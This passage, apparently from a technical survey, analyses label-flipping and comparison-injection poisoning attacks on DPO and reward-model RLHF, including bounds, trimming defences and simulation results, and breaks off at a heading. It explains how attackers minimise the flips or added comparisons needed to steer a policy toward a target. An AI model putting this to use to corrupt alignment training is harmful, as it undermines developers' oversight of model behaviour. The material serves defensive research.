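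They also state a theorem that the loss under any distribution in the KL ball is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes with more data. This cannot hold for the whole ball, because the ball includes the recorded distribution, whose average loss in the same illustration with β′ = 1 is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.45. The inequality holds for the favourable distribution that the method selects.

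Whether a poorly fitted comparison should get more or less weight depends on why the policy disagrees with its label. Xu and colleagues want a policy that still works when the users differ from the annotators. For that purpose, such a comparison should get more weight because it may represent people whom the dataset under-represents. More weight is harmful if someone has flipped the label, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

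With the clean 80-to-20 labels, KLDPO at τ = 1 gives A 67%, DPO gives 80%, and Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 gives 94%. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO gives A 100% until flips remove A's majority, and 0% after that. Down-weighting high-loss comparisons protects the majority view, but it also down-weights honest disagreement as if it were error. It also relies on the policy having first learned mostly correct preferences, because at the start of training every loss is log 2 and all the weights are equal.

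KLDPO has a worst-case guarantee that is relevant to flipped labels. If an attacker flips a fraction α of the labels, deleting those comparisons gives a distribution at a KL divergence of −log(1 − α) from the recorded one, or 0.105 for 10%. If the radius of the KL ball is at least that large, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss over the untouched comparisons. The bound is loose because the ball also contains distributions that give extra weight to the flipped comparisons, and training prioritises fitting these distributions.

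WDPO's exact objective is difficult to optimise, so Xu and colleagues approximate it by adding a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. For a log-linear policy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the feature difference has length βσ(−z)·‖θ − θ_ref‖, so this penalty also falls mainly on comparisons that the policy ranks opposite to their labels. The approximation assumes that the radius shrinks like 1/√n. A flip moves a data point by a fixed distance, so a radius of that size is guaranteed to cover only a fixed number of flips, however large the dataset.

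For both methods, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated parameter approaches the robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error would therefore take 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. They attribute the gap to difficulties in the analysis and leave open whether the rate can be improved. The theorems assume samples from the original distribution, so they give no error bound for an attacked dataset.

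*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead defines the set of distributions by total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Whichever αN labels are flipped, a ball of radius α around the corrupted dataset contains the clean one. However, the method is designed for changes in the prompts, and its guarantee for log-linear policies concerns whether the optimisation converges.

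*TPO* (2026) fixes the prompts and responses and lets only the labels vary, which is closer to a flip attack. In the simplest case, an adversary can move a probability ρ from the recorded label to the other one, and does so only if that raises the loss. By the flip identity, the worst-case loss is then ℓ(z) + ρ·max(0, z), which equals label smoothing whenever the policy agrees with the label. The best gap is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), so the policy becomes more cautious as ρ grows. *TPO* likewise derives a one-sided penalty and a finite target gap that shrinks as the uncertainty grows. Label smoothing is therefore a reasonable precaution against an adversary, although it fails as a correction for random errors.

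### Any K flips

Yang and colleagues make no assumptions about how the attacker chooses which labels to flip, except that there are at most K of them. Their defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest scores β‖vᵢ‖ and trains on the rest. Since flipping a label does not change the score, an attacker who can alter only labels cannot influence which comparisons are removed. However, Trim-K does not identify the flipped labels, so it may remove K correct ones and keep every flipped one.

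Let G be the comparisons that remain and A the flipped ones. The gradient that the defender follows differs from the gradient of clean DPO on the full dataset by

(∇F_G − ∇F) + (1/(N − K)) · Σ_{i in A and G} βvᵢ.

F is the average clean loss over all N comparisons and F_G is the average clean loss over G. The first term is the clean-data bias, which would exist without any attack because the defender has discarded data. The second is the surviving attack effect. If δ is the highest score left in G, K flips can contribute at most

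Kδ/(N − K).

The bias is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K removed scores. The two limits follow from the triangle inequality and because the norm of a comparison's gradient is at most its score. Yang and colleagues prove that the sum of the two limits bounds the gradient error for every attack that flips at most K labels.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the comparisons but reduces the weight of the top K. The comparison with rank r gets the weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/T), where T is a temperature, and comparisons ranked after K keep a weight of 1. The method approaches Trim-K when T is small and ordinary DPO when T is large. The surviving effect is at most the sum of the K largest weighted scores divided by the total weight.

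Suppose that β = 1 and a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, 100 with a score of 2 and 900 with a score of 0.2. With K = 100 and T = 50, the bounds on the gradient error are:

| Method | Attack effect | Clean-data bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.235 |
| Trim-K | 0.022 | 0.220 | 0.242 |

Trimming reduces the possible attack effect to a ninth, but its total bound is larger than that of undefended DPO. This holds for any dataset, because the bound for DPO is S/N and the closed-form bound for Trim-K contains S/N plus two further terms. The theorem therefore does not establish that trimming is better than no defence, and Yang and colleagues say that it does not rank defences.

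Trimming may be worthwhile because its real bias can be far below the bound. The bias is zero if the removed comparisons have the same average gradient as the rest. At the start of training, every gradient's length is half its score, which halves the bias bound to 0.110 and lowers Trim-K's total to 0.132. Removing the highest-scoring comparisons should help most when an attack targets them, as in Yang and colleagues' simulations.

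To get from gradients to parameters, they compare two runs of gradient descent with the same starting point and step size η, one on the clean DPO loss and one on the defended loss. If Δ bounds the gradient error and μ is the minimum curvature of the defended loss, the distance e between the runs satisfies

e after the next step ≤ (1 − ημ)·e + ηΔ.

At each training step, curvature shrinks the existing distance and the gradient error adds to it, so the distance never exceeds Δ/μ, however long training lasts. The KL divergence between the two policies is therefore at most (Δ/μ)²/2 on every prompt.

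The argument assumes that both runs stay within a distance R of θ_ref. They are therefore at most 2R apart, and the theorem improves on that bound only if Δ is below 2Rμ. If training moves θ in all d directions, μ is at most β²/d, because the average squared length of a feature difference is at most 4 and is divided among those directions. With 384 features, β = 1 and R = 1, Δ would have to be below 0.0052, and the total for Trim-K in the table is nearly fifty times that.

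The quadratic penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² adds λ to the curvature, and inside the region its pull towards the reference is at most λR, so the parameter bound becomes

(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ).

The penalty tightens the bound whenever Δ/μ is greater than R. With Δ = 0.242 and the largest possible μ, the bound falls from 93 without a penalty to 3.3 at λ = 0.1 and 1.2 at λ = 1. The bound approaches R as λ grows, because a heavily penalised policy stays at the reference while the clean policy may be R away. When λ is that large, the defence resists the attack mainly because the policy learns little from any label, correct or not.

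The developer must also supply K. If K is too high, the method discards clean data for no benefit. If K is too low, the stated guarantee fails, but a weaker one still holds. With M actual flips, the attack effect is at most Mδ/(N − K). A developer without trusted labels cannot directly check either quantity.

### How the error grows with the corrupted fraction

In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study an adversary who inspects the dataset and then chooses the values of up to αn of its n labels. Their analysis already covers strategic flips, although Yang and colleagues present their own methods as the first DPO algorithms designed for them. For log-linear DPO, Zhou and colleagues show that the lost reward grows at most like √α/γ, plus a sampling error of order √(d/n)/γ that vanishes with more data. One step of the proof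 shows that, in a norm that discounts well-covered directions, αn flips can shift the average gradient by at most √α, whichever labels the adversary picks.

If the feature differences cover every direction with strength at least ξ, the parameter error from corruption falls to α/(γξ). Yang and colleagues' bound has the same form, a gradient shift proportional to α, divided by a minimum curvature.

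When there are no random errors to correct, the loss in these theorems is the ordinary DPO loss with a limit on the length of θ. The rates therefore describe how gradually undefended DPO deteriorates and are not evidence for a defence.

To protect annotators' privacy, a developer can flip each label with a known probability ε before storing it and later train with a form of the rDPO loss. Zhou and colleagues find that the corruption term stays at √α/γ if the adversary acts before this randomisation, but grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) if the adversary acts afterwards. That factor is 1.25 for a 10% flip rate and 5 for 40%. The term grows because the corrected loss magnifies every stored label, including the adversary's, to compensate for the randomisation. When all errors are random, their analysis also improves the general reward guarantee for rDPO from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2).

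Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow the adversary to alter both the features and the labels of a fraction α of the comparisons. Their methods fit a reward model and then a policy, so they are not versions of DPO. They fit the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, which alternates between fitting the parameters and dropping the αn comparisons that are least likely under the current fit. This trimming is a hard version of Dr. DPO's reweighting. It depends on how well each comparison fits, whereas Trim-K depends only on how far apart the comparison's features are.

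| Result | Coverage of the data | Error that more data cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, labels only, DPO | Limited relative to every policy in the class | √α, in lost reward |
| Zhou and colleagues, labels only | Every direction | α/ξ, in parameters |
| Mandal and colleagues, labels and features | Every direction | Slightly worse than α/ξ, in lost reward |
| Mandal and colleagues, labels and features | Directions relevant to the target policy | α^(1/4), in lost reward |
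| Mandal and colleagues, labels and features | A different condition on the target policy | √α, in lost reward |

The table omits constants and powers of d. Some of the constants are large. For example, the factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and Zhou and colleagues report that an earlier proof by Mandal and colleagues wrongly omitted it. For label flips alone, discarding poorly fitted comparisons does not improve these rates, since the untrimmed estimate already achieves α/ξ. Such trimming helps more against altered features, which can give a single comparison far more influence than a flip can.

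None of these results proves that α/ξ is the best possible rate for DPO, though Zhou and colleagues conjecture that it is. The nearest lower bound is for reinforcement learning from recorded numerical rewards. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a linear model with d features, an adversary who corrupts a fraction α of the data can force a loss of order dα on any method, even if the adversary changes only the rewards. At best, the conjectured rate for DPO also scales as dα, because ξ cannot exceed 1/d when feature differences have length at most 1.

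Zhang and colleagues also prove that, without full coverage, no method can adapt to an unknown level of corruption. Nobody has shown that the same holds for preference labels, but if it does, a better algorithm could not remove trimming's need to guess K.

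## Theory of the comparison with reward-model RLHF

DPO and reward-model RLHF learn from the same labels, so a developer choosing between them may want to know which one wrong labels harm more. For log-linear policies, the two methods produce the same policy in one case, whether or not the labels are correct. Any difference in how easily they can be corrupted must arise when the conditions of that case don't hold.

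### When the two methods coincide

Four conditions define the matched case:

- the reward is linear, r_φ(x, y) = φ·ψ(x, y);
- the policy and the reference policy are log-linear in the same features ψ;
- neither method adds a penalty beyond the KL term;
- the developer solves every optimisation problem exactly.

Substituting φ = β(θ − θ_ref), as before, turns the DPO loss into the reward-model loss. Both methods therefore produce the policy with parameter θ_ref + φ̂/β, where φ̂ is the best-fitting reward parameter.

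This argument holds whether or not the labels are correct. Flipping a label replaces v with −v in both losses, so the losses still coincide. If K flips take DPO to a target policy, the same K flips take reward-model RLHF there, and the minimum number of flips needed is the same for both methods.

Yang and colleagues derive a flip identity for reward models that agrees with this. For any differentiable reward model, flipping a label adds

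∇r_φ(x, y_w) − ∇r_φ(x, y_l)

to the gradient of that comparison's loss, where y_w is the response preferred before the flip. With a linear reward, this is simply v, whatever the value of φ. The corresponding shift in DPO is βv. The extra β comes from the chain rule, because changing θ by a small amount changes φ by β times as much.

When β is below 1, a flip still changes the final policy as much in DPO as in RLHF, even though the DPO gradient is β times the reward-model gradient. The curvature of the DPO loss is β² times as large, so the same flip moves θ by 1/β times as much as it moves φ, and RLHF then divides φ by β in its second stage. In the 100-annotator example with β = 0.5, the fitted reward gap is 1.39, and both methods give A a probability of 94%. After 40 flips against A, the gap is −0.41 and both give A 31%.

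Yang and colleagues do not extend their attack guarantees to RLHF, because the effect of a distorted reward on the final policy can depend on the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the policy class. In the matched case, the reinforcement-learning stage passes the distortion on to the policy unchanged.

### When the policy class is too small

The policy class is misspecified if it does not contain the optimal policy. Suppose a prompt has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards 0, 2 and 1, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives y₂ a probability of 67%. If the policy class has only the single feature from the earlier example, with values 0, 0.5 and 1, the ratio of y₂ to y₁ must equal that of y₃ to y₂, so no policy in the class can make y₂ the most likely response.

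Annotators compare y₁ with y₂ and y₂ with y₃, and there are enough labels to ignore sampling error. Response y₂ beats y₁ 88% of the time, and y₃ beats y₂ 27% of the time. A reward model with a separate parameter for each response recovers the true reward gaps from these labels, no matter how many comparisons each pair receives. The second stage of RLHF then finds the best policy in the class.

DPO has to fit a single number, the log of the shared ratio, to both pairs at once. Its solution depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

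| Method | Comparisons that are between y₁ and y₂ | Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Average reward | KL-penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Reward-model RLHF | Any share above zero and below 100% | 23%, 32%, 45% | 1.09 | 1.055 |
| DPO | 50% | 24%, 32%, 44% | 1.08 | 1.055 |
| DPO | 90% | 4%, 17%, 79% | 1.14 | 0.653 |
| DPO | 10% | 58%, 28%, 14% | 0.71 | 0.559 |

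In the last row, DPO makes the worst response the most likely one and earns less reward than the policy it started from, even though the labels are accurate. With an even split, DPO does almost exactly as well as RLHF.

The two methods weight their errors differently. For a log-linear policy, the RLHF solution satisfies

θ − θ_ref = (1/β) · Var_π(ψ)⁻¹ · Cov_π(ψ, r),

with a single prompt and an invertible variance matrix. This is a least-squares regression of the reward on the features, with each response weighted by the probability that the trained policy itself gives it. DPO is a logistic regression that weights each pair by its frequency in the dataset. When the reward is linear in the features, both regressions can fit it perfectly and the weights do not matter.

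RLHF does better in this example only because its reward model is richer than its policy. If the reward model were limited to the policy's single feature, it would also be misspecified, and optimising the fitted reward would produce exactly the policies in the DPO rows.

However, a richer reward model does not necessarily protect against an attacker. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, 900 between y₁ and y₂ and 100 between y₂ and y₃, and the attacker wants to return the policy to the uniform reference. Against DPO this takes about 320 flips, because all 1,000 labels are used to estimate the same parameter. Against RLHF it takes only 15 flips among the 100 labels on the second pair, which reduce y₃'s wins over y₂ from 27 to 12 and make y₃'s estimated reward equal to y₁'s. With 500 comparisons of each pair, both methods need about 75 flips.

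So the separate parameters that stop a common pair from distorting the rest of the policy also let an attacker concentrate on a rare pair. The counts are not evidence that DPO is the better choice for this dataset because, even without an attack, its policy scores well below the reference policy on the KL-penalised objective.

### When the reward and the policy have different numbers of features

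The reward and the policy can have different feature maps, which is a second departure from the matched case. The number of features then affects how much data each method needs. Nika and colleagues (2024) assumed linear rewards and log-linear policies, and compared the methods by the number of comparisons, the dimensions of the reward and policy classes, and β. They derived minimax bounds, which concern the hardest problem in a given class, on how far each method's policy falls short of the best one.

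By a standard large-sample calculation, a correctly specified logistic regression with d parameters estimates reward gaps with a typical error of about √(4d/n) after n comparisons, if most comparisons are close to even. With 10,000 comparisons, this error is 0.06 for a reward with 10 features and 0.39 for a policy with 384. RLHF therefore has an advantage if a simple reward determines the optimal behaviour but the policy needs many features to express it. DPO has the advantage if the reward model has many unnecessary features and a smaller policy class still contains the optimal policy.

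Reward error affects the policy more when β is small. A policy's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, and for small errors that divergence is the variance of the reward error divided by 2β². The shortfall is therefore roughly proportional to d/(βn), where d is the number of parameters fitted to the labels and n is the number of comparisons. Halving β doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same shortfall. In the matched case this applies equally to DPO and RLHF, because d is the same for both.

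Feature dimensions also limit which policies an attacker can reach. Suppose the reward model has one feature, length, while the policy has features for length and topic. RLHF can then change the policy only along the length feature, whatever the labels. An attacker therefore cannot use the labels to make the model promote a particular topic, except to the extent that topic correlates with length. The same attacker may succeed against DPO if the dataset compares responses that differ in topic. The restriction that protects RLHF from this attack also prevents it from learning about topic from correct labels.

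Nika and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which every log-linear target can be reached with some linear reward. They assume that the policy features can express everything the reward features can. This ensures that the optimal policy for every linear reward is log-linear, but the attacker needs the reverse condition, in which the reward features can express any difference between the target and the reference. The length example satisfies their assumption but still contains targets that no linear reward can reach. The two conditions are equivalent when both methods use the same features.

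### What the second stage can change

In its second stage, RLHF samples new responses and can use unlabelled prompts. Neither adds evidence about what people prefer, because a reward model fitted to the original comparisons scores the new responses. In the matched case, the second stage has the same solution for any set of prompts that covers every direction in which the policy can change. When the policy is misspecified, new samples matter because they let RLHF weight its errors by what the policy produces.

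Sampling also does not determine the weights in directions that the comparisons leave undetermined. Under either method, gradient descent that starts with a reward of zero, or with the policy at the reference, does not change those weights.

In practice, the second stage is only approximate. Nika and colleagues (2024) also analyse approximate optimisation and prove that the optimisation error decays exponentially for both methods. The number of steps needed to bring this error below the sampling error therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. For log-linear policies, then, imperfect optimisation is a weak reason to expect a lasting difference between the methods.

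A developer may still stop the second stage early. In the 100-annotator example with β = 1, exact optimisation gives A a probability of 80% with clean labels and 40% after 40 flips. If training covers only half the distance from a uniform reference to the optimal θ, these figures become 67% and 45%. The flips now lower A's probability by 22 percentage points rather than 40, but the policy has also learned less from the clean labels. Stopping DPO halfway would have the same effect.

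### Attacks that add comparisons

Nika and colleagues' 2025 paper is the most direct theoretical comparison of DPO and reward-model RLHF under attack. It studies data injection, leaves label flips to future work, and contains no experiments. The attacker knows the reference policy, any existing data and how the developer trains, and tries to bring the trained policy within a chosen distance of a target policy π† by adding as few preference comparisons as possible.

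The theory covers two settings. In the augmentation setting, the attacker adds comparisons to an existing clean dataset. In the synthesis setting, the attacker writes the entire dataset. The theory assumes in both settings that the attacker can find two responses with any required feature difference. This is a strong assumption for language, because the attacker would have to find two real texts whose features differ by a chosen list of several hundred numbers.

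They also depart from the matched case by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖φ‖² to the reward-model loss and (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the DPO loss.

The synthesis setting shows most clearly how they count comparisons. Let φ† be the reward parameter that leads to the target. Training on the attacker's comparisons ends at φ† if the gradient is zero there:

Σᵢ σ(−φ†·vᵢ)·vᵢ = λφ†.

Taking the dot product of both sides with φ† and writing tᵢ = φ†·vᵢ gives

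Σᵢ tᵢ / (1 + exp(tᵢ)) = λ‖φ†‖².

The function t/(1 + exp(t)) has a maximum ξ ≈ 0.278, at t ≈ 1.28. Each comparison contributes at most ξ to the sum, so the attacker needs at least λ‖φ†‖²/ξ comparisons. If t is much smaller than 1.28, the two responses are so similar that the label has little effect. If t is much larger, the comparison also has little effect, because the target reward already gives the label a high probability.

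Using a 2016 result by Liu and Zhu on choosing training data for logistic regression, Nika and colleagues show that an attacker can achieve this minimum, rounded up, by repeating a single comparison whose feature difference is parallel to φ†. Because feature differences have length at most 2, the attacker can use the best value of t only if ‖φ†‖ is at least 0.64. A target closer to the reference requires more comparisons than the formula gives.

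The same steps for DPO give λ‖θ† − θ_ref‖²/ξ. Nika and colleagues round this up to an even number because their construction uses equal numbers of two kinds of comparison. Substituting φ = β(θ − θ_ref) turns DPO into the same regression as the reward model, so DPO itself does not require the rounding.

The table gives their main bounds for policies trained with a KL penalty. It leaves out rounding. D is the distance ‖θ† − θ_ref‖, n̄ is the number of existing comparisons, θ̄ is the DPO solution on the existing data, and s is the distance from θ† that the attacker will accept.

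| Setting | Reward-model RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | At most λ‖φ†‖²/ξ | At least and at most λ(D − s)²/ξ |
| Augmentation, lower bound | None given | λ(D − s)²/ξ − n̄ |
| Augmentation, upper bound | (λ‖φ†‖² + 2n̄‖φ†‖)/ξ | About (n̄β + λ)·‖θ† − θ̄‖·(3‖θ†‖ + ‖θ_ref‖)/ξ, for small s |

The upper and lower bounds for DPO in the synthesis setting have the same form but hold for different values of s. The upper bound requires s to be small enough that every policy within that distance counts as a success, while the lower bound requires s to be large enough that every successful policy lies within it.

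They also analyse RLHF without a KL penalty. The optimal policy then always gives the response with the highest reward, so the target policy must be deterministic. The attacker has to make the target better than every alternative by some margin, and in the synthesis setting the bound on the number of comparisons grows with the square of that margin. The bound also includes the number of prompt–response pairs, which is very large for language. DPO has no counterpart to this case because its loss is constant when β = 0.

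In the augmentation setting, the attacker must also offset the influence of the clean data. The lower bound for DPO subtracts n̄ because it assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the existing comparisons are ones the attacker would have written anyway. The bound becomes uninformative once n̄ exceeds λ(D − s)²/ξ, so Nika and colleagues note that it is useful only when the target is far from the reference or the dataset is small.

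Their formula for the exact minimum in this setting is less reliable than the bounds because it includes only the part of the clean gradient along φ†. If the gradient at φ† were perpendicular to φ†, the formula would give zero, although the attacker would still have to cancel the gradient. The RLHF upper bound in the table avoids this problem by using the gradient's full length.

Yang and colleagues describe this work as showing that the attacker must add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset. This is true for a fixed target that the clean data oppose, although the work's bounds do not establish it, because only the upper bounds grow with n̄. Each added comparison changes the gradient of the reward-model loss by less than 2, while the gradient from the clean data at the target grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The same argument applies to DPO,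 with 2β in place of 2.

### Whether DPO itself resists distant targets

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods by dividing the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. The result, κ₁, satisfies

comparisons needed against DPO ≥ κ₁ · comparisons needed against RLHF.

They observe that κ₁ grows with the distance between the target and the reference policy. They conclude from this that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves away, because DPO tends more strongly to stay near the reference.

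However, the reward parameter φ† also depends on that distance. When both methods use the same features, φ† = β(θ† − θ_ref). Substituting this into the synthesis counts gives λD²/ξ for DPO and λβ²D²/ξ for RLHF, so DPO needs 1/β² times as many comparisons as RLHF for every target.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, an attacker who writes the whole dataset needs 360 comparisons against DPO and 4 against RLHF for a target at distance 10. At distance 20, the attacker needs 1,438 and 15. Before rounding, the DPO number is 100 times the RLHF number at both distances. With β = 1, the attacker needs the same number against both methods, apart from rounding, and with β = 2, a quarter as many against DPO as against RLHF.

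The ratio arises because the same λ penalises DPO 1/β² times as heavily as the reward model. If the developer replaces λ in the DPO loss with λβ², the two losses match again, and so do the counts.

The case β = 1 also shows that κ₁ can be misleading when there is existing data. The two penalised losses are then identical, so for every target the attacker needs the same comparisons against both methods. Yet with 1,000 existing comparisons, λ = 1 and no tolerance, κ₁ is about 0.05 at distance 100 and 0.33 at distance 1,000, and approaches 1 as the distance grows. Here κ₁ rises only because the two bounds become tighter.

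With β below 1, the true ratio can rise with distance in the augmentation setting, but the penalties are still responsible. Suppose the existing data are the 100 labels that favour A by 80 to 20, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. The attacker adds labels that favour B on the same pair until training reaches a chosen negative reward gap. If that gap is −g, the required number of added labels is

(80 + cg)·(1 + exp(g)) − 100,

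where c is 0.1 for the reward model and 0.1/β² = 10 for DPO.

| Target reward gap | Reward-model RLHF | DPO, same λ | DPO, λ multiplied by β² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 198 | 235 | 198 |
| −2 | 573 | 739 | 573 |
| −4 | 4,371 | 6,572 | 4,371 |

With the same λ, DPO needs 19% more added labels than RLHF for the nearest target and 50% more for the farthest. The difference grows because the penalty's pull increases as the policy moves away, while the pull of the clean labels is bounded. In the last column, where the penalties match, DPO has no advantage at any distance.

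The heavier penalty also makes DPO learn less from clean labels. Before any attack, the fitted reward gap in this example is 1.38 for the reward model and 0.90 for DPO with the same λ. A developer using RLHF could get the same resistance, with the same reduction in what is learned from clean labels, by increasing the penalty on the reward model a hundredfold.

Early stopping can produce a similar imbalance without an explicit penalty. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes θ by ηβ times the reward-model gradient, which changes the implicit reward parameter by ηβ² times that gradient. At β = 0.1, DPO therefore needs a learning rate 100 times that of the reward model to follow the same path. If a developer trains both with the same learning rate for the same number of steps, the DPO policy will move much less than the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and may look more robust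 to wrong labels for that reason alone.

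## Simulations with fixed text features

Many of the bounds on attacks and defences are too loose to predict the outcome on a particular dataset, but simulations with fixed text features can give more definite results. A pretrained encoder with frozen weights turns each prompt and response into a vector, and training adjusts only a linear layer on top. This makes the policy log-linear, so the flip identity holds exactly.

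A policy of this kind only assigns probabilities to responses that the experimenter supplies, so it can't write text. It takes little compute to train. Yang and colleagues ran their main defence experiments, with 160,000 comparisons and four attack scenarios, on a single Apple computer in about two hours.

Some of the theory's other assumptions hold only roughly. In their attack paper of May 2026, Yang and colleagues used 768 features from the encoder DistilBERT. The longest feature difference was 3.47, although the theory assumes a maximum of 2. In their defence paper of October 2026, they used 384 features from a smaller encoder, MiniLM, and rescaled every vector to length 1. They trained on random batches, although the paper's stability theorems assume that every step uses the whole dataset. Both papers set β to 1, ten times the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for language models.

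### Recovering planted attacks

Yang and colleagues tested their lattice and greedy searches on attacks they had planted. They picked some labels at random, added up the gradient shifts that flipping those labels would cause, and gave the search that sum as its target. A perfect attack therefore existed in every trial, and they mainly measured the share of planted flips that the search found.

The first tests used artificial gradient shifts drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The lattice search used 20 shifts of length 1 in 64 dimensions, with five planted flips. It found nearly all the flips when M, the constant that sets the penalty per flip, was small. It began to fail at about M = 0.68, above which the separation condition no longer holds. The theorem that keeps every coefficient within ±1 requires M to be at least 1.69, so it does not cover the small values at which the search worked.

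Yang and colleagues tested the greedy search on 200 shifts in 200 dimensions with a coherence of 0.197. The recovery theorem covers up to three flips at that coherence. The search found every planted flip within that limit, and its success rate fell only gradually as the number of planted flips rose towards 60. The theorem's limit is therefore a poor estimate of the number of flips at which the search stops being useful.

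They then repeated the tests on comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from Reddit votes. With seven planted flips among 50 comparisons, the lattice search worked almost perfectly for M below about 1.32. In a head-to-head test, both searches found exactly the seven planted flips. The lattice search took 0.69 seconds and the greedy search took 0.00014 seconds, about 5,000 times less.

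Coherence mattered more in a larger test of the greedy search, with ten planted flips among 401 comparisons. The search did better on a subset chosen for low coherence (0.26) than on a random subset (coherence 0.81). On the random subset, it made more wrong choices as the budget grew, and some of the later choices moved it further from the target.

The tests planted each attack by flipping a few random labels and using the resulting policy as the target. This guaranteed that the target was reachable, whereas a real attacker's target may not be.

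The tests were also easy because none of them had more comparisons than features, so linear algebra alone would almost certainly have revealed the planted flips. The tests are a fair check of the theorems, but they provide little evidence about large datasets, where comparisons outnumber features.

### How far the planted attacks moved the policy

Yang and colleagues also retrained the policy to measure the flips' effect. On the set of 50 comparisons, the seven flips moved the policy 0.224 away from the one trained on clean labels, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in response probabilities. The policies trained on the recovered flips and on the planted flips were only 0.012 apart. From these two distances, they conclude that the attack moves the policy towards its target.

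The 0.012 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it barely changed across the whole range of M, even where the search found few of the planted flips. When the search flips almost no labels, they stay nearly clean, so the distance should have risen towards 0.224. The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from training runs of different lengths, in which case they can't be compared directly.

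Yang and colleagues suggest instead that different sets of flips can produce similar policies when there are so few comparisons. On either explanation, the count of recovered flips establishes that the search found the right ones, but a small distance does not. The 0.224 figure is good evidence that flipping 14% of the labels changed the policy.

### Making an existing attack cheaper

Kusaka and colleagues started from existing label-flipping attacks instead of planting their own, and applied their minimum-cost program, with rounding, to each one. They took their features from language models and checked that each feature matrix had full row rank, which requires at least as many comparisons as features, so their experiments cover the case that the planted tests leave out.

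The method substantially reduced the number of flips, especially when the reward model had few features relative to the number of comparisons, as the theory predicts.

In other attack experiments, too, the number of labels flipped is only an upper limit on the number the attack needed, so a developer who treats it as a safety threshold could badly overestimate the model's robustness. Reducing the number of flips does, however, depend on the attacker knowing the features, because a smaller set of flips that produces the same reward under one encoder may not do so under another.

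### Testing the defences

In their defence paper, Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%. They chose the labels at random, by taking the comparisons with the highest impact scores β‖v‖, or with the greedy search for a targeted attack. They gave the defences the correct number of flips.

The main measure is the KL divergence of the clean-data policy from the policy under test, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts. Each prompt has 100 candidate responses, two from the original comparison and 98 drawn at random from a pool of training responses. A divergence of 0.018 means the two policies place at most 9% of their probability differently on average, and 0.289 means at most 38%.

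This measures how far the policy has moved from the clean policy, not how good its responses are. Two policies equally far from the clean one could differ greatly in quality, and the clean policy itself learned from Reddit votes. Most of the candidates are replies to other prompts, so the measure depends heavily on how a policy treats irrelevant text.

The table gives the final divergences, where lower is better. "Penalty" means the quadratic penalty with λ = 0.001. In the clean column, the trimming methods correctly assume no flips.

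| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
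| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The random-flip results are averages over ten sets of flips. The other two attack columns each use one fixed attack, so small differences in those columns may not appear in another sample of comparisons.

### When trimming works

Trim-K does best against the highest-impact flips, cutting the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This test favours Trim-K because the attacker and the defender rank the comparisons by the same score and use the same K, so trimming removes every flipped label.

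The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data. Trim-K ends at the same value when no labels are flipped and the defender wrongly assumes that 48,000 are. In that situation, Soft-Trim-K worsens the result by only 0.007. Soft-Trim-K is weaker against the attack because, at the temperature Yang and colleagues chose, the flipped comparisons keep about 38% of their weight on average.

Because the features have length 1, the squared length of a feature difference is 2 − 2cos(α), where α is the angle between the two response vectors. Trim-K therefore removes the pairs whose encoded responses differ most.

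At the other extreme, 35,256 of the 160,000 comparisons have a score of exactly zero. The encoder reads at most 256 tokens, starting with the prompt, so in many of these pairs a long Reddit post probably fills the limit and the encoder never reads the responses. Flipping a label in a zero-score pair does not affect the policy, so the attacker's 48,000 flips amount to 38% of the 124,744 comparisons that can affect it.

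Trimming helps little against random flips, because the flipped labels are no more likely than others to have high scores. Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K improve on DPO by 0.002 and 0.004, with standard deviations across the ten trials of 0.003 and 0.002. rDPO works better here, reducing the divergence to a quarter of DPO's. It was designed for random errors, and Yang and colleagues gave it the true error rate.

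### The targeted attack

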